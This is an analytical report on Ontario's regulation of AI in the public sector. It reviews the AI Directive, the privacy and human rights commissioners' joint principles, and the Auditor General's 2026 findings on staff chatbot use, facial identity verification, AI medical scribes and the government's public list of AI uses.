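The Law Commission wanted the most written into the statute. Its amendments would have applied section 5 to every public body automatically. Before using an AI system, a body would have had to enter it in a provincial registry and complete an impact assessment covering human rights and fair procedure. It would also have had to tell people when AI helped make a decision about them, and that they could contest the decision. An AI commissioner independent of the government would have reviewed the law within two years. Regulations would still have defined the risk categories and the criteria for bans, but the Law Commission wanted minimum requirements that cabinet could not remove by itself. Ryan Fritsch, one of its lawyers, told Law360 that cabinet can approve regulations "without direct legislative oversight".

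Tessono and colleagues proposed testing each regulation against a human rights assessment, which would limit cabinet's discretion without fixing the rules in advance. They also cautioned against relying on outside technical standards, because researchers do not yet agree on how to measure responsible AI. That is a problem for section 8, which gives the minister full discretion over standards. The Ontario Chamber of Commerce agreed with the critics that the bill lacked meaningful enforcement, and suggested an independent regulator, possibly the privacy commissioner. After the bill passed, Kosseim said that the lack of transparency and independent oversight should concern Ontarians (Singh, 2024, *New Ontario law regulating AI in public sector has significant shortcomings*).

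The government's case has weakened in the two years since then. Cabinet can make a regulation without a vote in the legislature, so the legislature has not caused the delay, and the government regulated cyber security in the meantime. Under the Law Commission's version, some duties would have applied from the day the Act came into force. A small town or children's aid society might have struggled to meet them, because it may have nobody who can assess an AI system, and the Dais brief itself said that new rules should come with money for expertise. But this is a reason to phase the duties in, and the government has not published a timetable for doing so.

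### The commissioners' joint principles

On 21 January 2026, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission issued their own *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* for the whole public sector. The document uses EDSTA's definition of AI. Its six principles are that AI systems should be valid and reliable, safe, protective of privacy, affirming of human rights, transparent and accountable.

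Some of the detail is more practical than anything in the Directive. Institutions should name a person responsible for pausing or retiring a system that becomes unsafe or unreliable. The Directive spells out this power only for security threats. Institutions should also keep records of training data, tests and failures to trace how a system works, and avoid using a system in the same way on very different groups, since treatment that looks neutral can still discriminate. The commissioners warned in their letter to the head of the public service, published by the Ontario Human Rights Commission, that without such detail, officials might mistake uniform treatment for equality.

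The commissioners called their guidance "urgent and pressing" because the government was still working on its AI regulations, according to Global News' *Ontario watchdogs release strategy for ‘responsible’ use of artificial intelligence*. Public bodies were already adopting AI, and the privacy commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, had received complaints, including one from university students about software that monitored them during exams. Kosseim hoped regulations would come "sooner rather than later" and give all public institutions "binding parameters".

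Scassa, who chairs the government's expert group on AI, read the joint principles as a response to the province's slowness. In *Ontario's Information & Privacy and Human Rights Commissioners issue joint Principles*, Scassa wrote that they fill a "governance gap" and that there had been "no obvious movement" on the AI regulations. The principles are voluntary, but the commissioners said they would use them to assess whether institutions meet their existing legal obligations on privacy and human rights. The privacy commissioner's office has also looked into AI note-taking tools and campus vending machines with face detection, and it has issued a decision on exam monitoring at McMaster University. Neither the Directive nor any EDSTA regulation on AI applied to that university.

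This fills only part of the gap, because each commissioner can act only under the laws their office oversees. Suppose a city used an unreliable model to decide which bridges to inspect first. If this involved no personal information or discrimination, neither commissioner would have an obvious reason to step in.

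## Four cases from the first two years

Most of the public evidence on how the Directive works in practice comes from one audit. Ontario's Auditor General, Shelley Spence, who reports to the legislature and not to cabinet, published it as a special report on 12 May 2026. She examined whether the Ministry had effective ways to set an AI strategy, choose secure tools and plan for the staff it would need. The audit ran from January to November 2025, most of the Directive's first year, and she concluded that the Ministry "did not have consistently effective processes and procedures in place".

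The auditor made ten recommendations. The Ministry accepted the five addressed to it, and Supply Ontario accepted four of its five and half of the remaining one. The Ministry also reported progress since November 2025, which the auditor has not verified. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario will follow up in two years, according to its *Ontario Auditor General Releases Four Special Reports* (2026).

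### Staff use of AI websites

The Directive covers publicly available tools, so a ministry should assess the risks before its analysts draft policy with a free chatbot. The Chief Information Security Officer must identify security controls for AI and see that they are in place.

The Auditor General of Ontario found few such controls. Between April and August 2025, about 12,000 staff visited some 400 AI websites on government devices. Microsoft Defender, a security tool that rates websites from zero to ten, gave 244 of these sites a score of five or lower, which the auditor treated as unsafe or unsecured. About 15% of the low-scoring sites were unrelated to work and featured inappropriate content.

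The main danger is that staff will paste someone's health card number or a vendor's contract into an AI website that keeps the data or trains its model on it. Defender could record the length of a query or the size of an uploaded file, but the Ministry had no control that stopped staff from uploading personal information by mistake. The Ministry could, however, block a site. In February 2025, the federal and British Columbia governments blocked one AI website over privacy and security concerns. Ontario warned its staff about the same site that month and blocked it in March.

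These figures measure exposure to risk, and the auditor did not report a leak from a ministry. The share for the 244 sites is based on the number of websites, not visits, so a site that one person opened once counts as much as a popular chatbot.

The government offered staff a safer tool, Microsoft Copilot Chat. It is the only generative AI website approved for them, and an agreement with Microsoft keeps the data in Canada. But from 22 April to 18 August 2025, Copilot Chat accounted for only about 6% of staff's use of generative AI websites, and other popular sites accounted for the rest. Staff who opened Copilot Chat in Chrome or Firefox without logging in to their government account could also bypass its data protection. The Ministry had offered a course on responsible AI use since January 2024, but it was voluntary, and 1,800 of 55,000 staff (3%) had completed it by August 2025.

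The government's own figures were more positive. In November 2025, Global News' *Ontario Public Service has highest Copilot use in Canada* described internal presentations that reported more than 15,000 weekly Copilot users, supposedly the most in the country. Both sets of figures could be right, because the presentations gave the number of users while the auditor measured Copilot's share of all use. Someone who opens Copilot once a week may use ChatGPT every day. Copilot may also have become more popular after August. The same article reported that the government banned staff from using other chatbots in most cases. The government's network did not enforce that ban for much of 2025.

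Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for the Directive, disputed the finding. "Co-Pilot is the product the public servants use," he said, according to a Canadian Press report carried by CJME. CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* reported that Crawford also said IT staff would speak to anyone they found using an unapproved site. In its written reply, which did more to address the problem, the Ministry told the auditor that it had blocked high-risk AI websites since the audit and was setting up regular reviews to find others. It also reported about 23,000 monthly Copilot users, roughly 42% of staff, but did not give an updated figure for Copilot's share of use, which would show whether staff had moved away from the other sites.

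The Directive's five steps were poorly suited to this problem because they begin when a ministry proposes to use AI, and an employee can paste a letter into a chatbot without any proposal. Blocking websites and making the course mandatory would do more to prevent this than another risk assessment. The Ministry has blocked websites and says it is still working out how to make sure all staff take the course.

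### The Document Verification Service

The Document Verification Service would let people prove their identity online when they register for government services. Users take a live video of themselves doing things such as smiling or turning their head, to show that they are real people. The system then uses facial recognition to match the face. The vendor is Interac, a Canadian payments company, whose *verify yourself using document verification* explains that the check compares the person with their government-issued photo ID. The Canada Revenue Agency already uses Interac's service to register people for online tax accounts. Ontario expects its version to eventually cover programs such as social assistance.

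A system like this can work well on average and still reject some groups much more often than others, so the Directive's human rights principle applies, as do its requirements that a ministry assess risks and apply controls. The Auditor General of Ontario found that the Ministry had relied on two test reports from the vendor, both older than the Directive. The first, from November 2022, covered 214 people, a group the vendor itself described as "too small" and not diverse enough. The second, from February 2023, covered a test of whether the system could detect fakes, such as a photograph held up to the camera. That test included people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70, but nobody in between or older.

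A sample of 214 provides very little evidence about small groups. Suppose 11 of the people tested, about 5%, belonged to one ethnic minority and the system accepted them all. A system that rejected 24% of that minority would still have about a 5% chance of accepting all 11, so the test could miss a rejection rate that high. The auditor found that the Ministry lacked the evidence to rule out discrimination, but did not find that the service discriminates. The Ministry had not challenged the vendor's reports, and it had no plan for more representative testing or for monitoring bias after launch.

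The auditor said this did not comply with the "AI Directive" requirements on relevant training data and diverse testing, but the Directive's published text does not contain those requirements. It directs ministries to consider discriminatory outcomes and use inclusive design, which have a similar aim, but does not mention representative samples. In their January 2026 letter, which the Ontario Human Rights Commission published, the province's privacy and human rights commissioners listed representative data among the things their own principles added.

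The AI Playbook is a more likely source than the AI Workbook, because the auditor describes the Playbook as a guide with "detailed explanations" of how to meet each requirement, and the auditor's list pairs each requirement with a "detailed explanation". Neither document appears to be public, so a person the service rejects cannot look up the testing standard the Ministry failed to meet. The standard is also slightly unclear, because one part of the list refers to Canada's population and another to Ontario's.

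The Ministry accepted the recommendation to validate vendors' tests. It told the auditor that its work on the service since the audit had included a phased rollout with diverse users and alternatives such as going in person. The in-person option matters because someone who is falsely rejected can still get the benefit by making a trip. The Ministry also cited a new approach of "grounding AI systems in curated, OPS-approved data sources". That may help a chatbot that answers questions from documents, but it has little bearing on face recognition.

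It is not clear whether anyone in Ontario can use the service yet. The auditor recorded its launch date as "not announced" in September 2025, and CP24 described the service as still planned in May 2026. The Ministry's reply refers to the service's "implementation" in the past tense, but there is no public sign of a launch.

### AI note-taking for doctors

An AI scribe records a medical appointment and drafts the clinical notes. The Ministry of Health started a program to bring scribes to doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists, and paid part of the cost. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, set up a list of approved vendors for these clinicians to buy from. Its *Enhancing Patient Care* (2025) told them that the approved products met provincial requirements for clinical functions, data security and privacy.

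The Auditor General of Ontario found that much of this assurance rested on the vendors' own word. In the first stage of the selection, vendors declared that they met the basic requirements. In the second, evaluators scored them out of 530 points, and a vendor needed 371 to win approval. Some of the criteria were:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
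| Presence in Ontario, such as headquarters and local partners | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Independent audit of security controls (a SOC 2 Type 2 report) | 20 | 4% | 7 |
| Controls on bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 2% | 3 |

No criterion had a minimum score. A vendor that got zero for accuracy, bias and all the security criteria, together worth 123 points, could still reach 407 with full marks elsewhere. Of the 20 approved vendors, 11 submitted no independent security report or certification, and five submitted no threat or privacy assessments.

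To test accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes. All 20 approved systems made at least one kind of error. Nine invented information, such as a statement that the doctor had found no masses when nobody had discussed them. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, and six did so in both.

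Two recordings are too few to show how often a scribe gets a drug wrong in practice, so these results don't establish a 60% error rate. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), an account of a meeting at which Spence presented the audit, notes that the findings apply to tools available up to the summer of 2025 and that such tools change quickly. But the test may have made the systems look better than they are. Vendors produced their notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them, but they could still have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

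Crawford's main reply was that the errors had arisen in testing. "That's not actually in operational use with doctors," the minister said, according to CJME, but then added that doctors who used scribes were saving five to seven hours a week. Spence replied that "it is in use" and that her own doctor had used one at a recent appointment. Crawford was right that the errors occurred in testing, but Supply Ontario approved the systems that made them, and on its website it credits the program with reducing clinicians' paperwork. Neither the minister nor Supply Ontario claimed that the tests had kept the worst systems off the list or that vendors had been made to fix the errors before approval, either of which would have made the reply stronger.

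Crawford also stressed that doctors make the final decisions. OntarioMD, a subsidiary of the province's medical association (Canadian HR Reporter, *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*), tells doctors to review every note, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. A tired doctor may well notice the wrong drug and still miss that a remark about anxiety was left out. Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) argue in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care* that clinical review does not guarantee accuracy.

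Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future and to require vendors to submit the results of bias tests. It said that all current contracts now require an annual SOC 2 report. But it refused to give security, bias and accuracy more weight, arguing that its mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them enough. This argument is weak because vendors met the mandatory criteria by declaring that they did. The agency promised only to "consider" live demonstrations and to study the "feasibility" of making doctors confirm their review. Live demonstrations are practical, since the C.D. Howe Institute records that Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded organization, included them when it chose vendors for a national scribe program.

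In an independent evaluation of that program, about 90% of clinicians rated the scribe as valuable, and roughly three-quarters reported saving time. Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use scribes, argued in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that the invented notes had distracted the public from the larger failure, Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' claims. They want independent checks in place before the agency buys its next major health system, a province-wide medical record for primary care. They have a point, since a doctor can correct a bad note but has no practical way to inspect a vendor's security.

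It is debatable whether the Directive applied to any of this. Supply Ontario is a provincial agency, so it must manage the risks when it uses AI to deliver its own programs. Here it drew up a list of products for others to use, most of whom work outside government. They can also buy scribes that are not on the list. But the Directive also covers AI that a public body procures to deliver a government program, and the Ministry of Health started and partly funded this one. The auditor did not accuse Supply Ontario of breaching the Directive, and recommended only that it follow the Directive's principles in future AI purchases. Neither the Directive nor any regulation under EDSTA governs how a doctor in a private clinic uses a scribe.

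An AI transcription tool caused a privacy breach at an Ontario hospital in September 2024, before the approved list existed. The tool, which a former staff member had used and the hospital had not approved, recorded a meeting about patients and sent the notes to current and former staff. The Directive would not have applied to the hospital, but health privacy law did.

### The public list of AI uses

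The list of AI use cases that the Directive requires appeared on 1 December 2025, exactly a year after the Directive took effect. The latest version available, which the Government of Ontario had online in late August 2026, has three entries:

- the OPS Generative AI Assistant, for writing, summarizing and answering questions, launched in May 2024;
- REGi, which finds and counts regulatory requirements in Ontario's laws, launched in June 2025;
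- an assistant that answers questions about policy for more than 10,000 social assistance staff, launched on 19 December 2025.

All three are internal tools, and the list describes the human oversight of each in the same words: a person "inputs a prompt and interprets the output". The third tool launched after the list first appeared, so the original version probably had only two entries.

Some omissions follow from the government's own exclusions, such as those for systems still in planning and for sensitive uses. The auditor's report offers a partial check, because it lists six "key" systems as of September 2025, some of which had not yet launched:

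| System in the audit | Purpose | Launch date in the audit | On the public list in August 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | General assistant for all staff | May 2024 | Yes, apparently as the OPS Generative AI Assistant |
| REGi | Finds regulatory requirements | June 2025 | Yes |
| Copilot for Microsoft 365 | Assistant built into Word, Outlook and other programs | Pilot in October 2024, wide release planned for December 2025 | No |
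| Cyber Control Tower | Answers staff questions about driver and vehicle transactions | Planned for December 2025 | No |
| Document Verification Service | Checks identity by face | Not announced | No |
| Position Information Questionnaire | Summarizes staff survey responses | Planned for October 2026 | No |

The last two did not need to be on the list in August if they had not launched. The other two absences are harder to explain. The wide release of Copilot for Microsoft 365 may have been delayed, or the government may treat it as part of the general assistant. The Cyber Control Tower may also be late, or officials may have judged it too sensitive to disclose. The list includes neither the reasons for omissions nor the number of systems officials have withheld, so readers cannot tell whether a missing system is delayed or withheld. Publishing that number would reveal little about any of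 the withheld systems.

The list also has one entry per tool, although the Directive applies to each use of AI. Government documents obtained by Global News suggested media monitoring and drafting news releases as good uses of AI. A single entry for the general assistant covers these uses and everything else staff do with it.

The social assistance tool is labelled "internal", but it could affect decisions about clients' benefits. It draws on legislation, policies and staff guides and, according to the list, does not use clients' files. But a caseworker could ask it whether a certain kind of income counts against a benefit, get a wrong answer and refuse someone on that basis. It is unclear whether looking up a rule makes AI "involved" in the decision, which would trigger the duty of public disclosure. An applicant would be unlikely to learn from the spreadsheet that a caseworker had used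 the tool.

The Government of Ontario does not direct readers of its list to the separate lists that provincial agencies must publish, so readers have to search for those agency by agency. Even a complete set might omit the AI scribes, since Supply Ontario could argue that it buys them for others and does not use them itself.

### How the cases compare

With both the identity service and the scribes, officials accepted a vendor's evidence without checking it properly. The identity service's vendor had even pointed out that its sample was too small. With AI websites, the Ministry's own monitoring had recorded the visits, but the Ministry had no one who would act on the records. No vendor misled anyone in that case.

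The Directive also applied differently to each case. It clearly applied to the identity service, where the auditor found non-compliance, but only arguably to the scribes. It covered staff's use of chatbots in principle, although its process depends on a ministry submitting a proposal. The public list may fully comply, because the Directive does not specify how complete or detailed a list must be.

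The risks to the public also differ. If the identity service has not launched, the Ministry can still test it properly, whereas doctors are already using AI scribes with patients.
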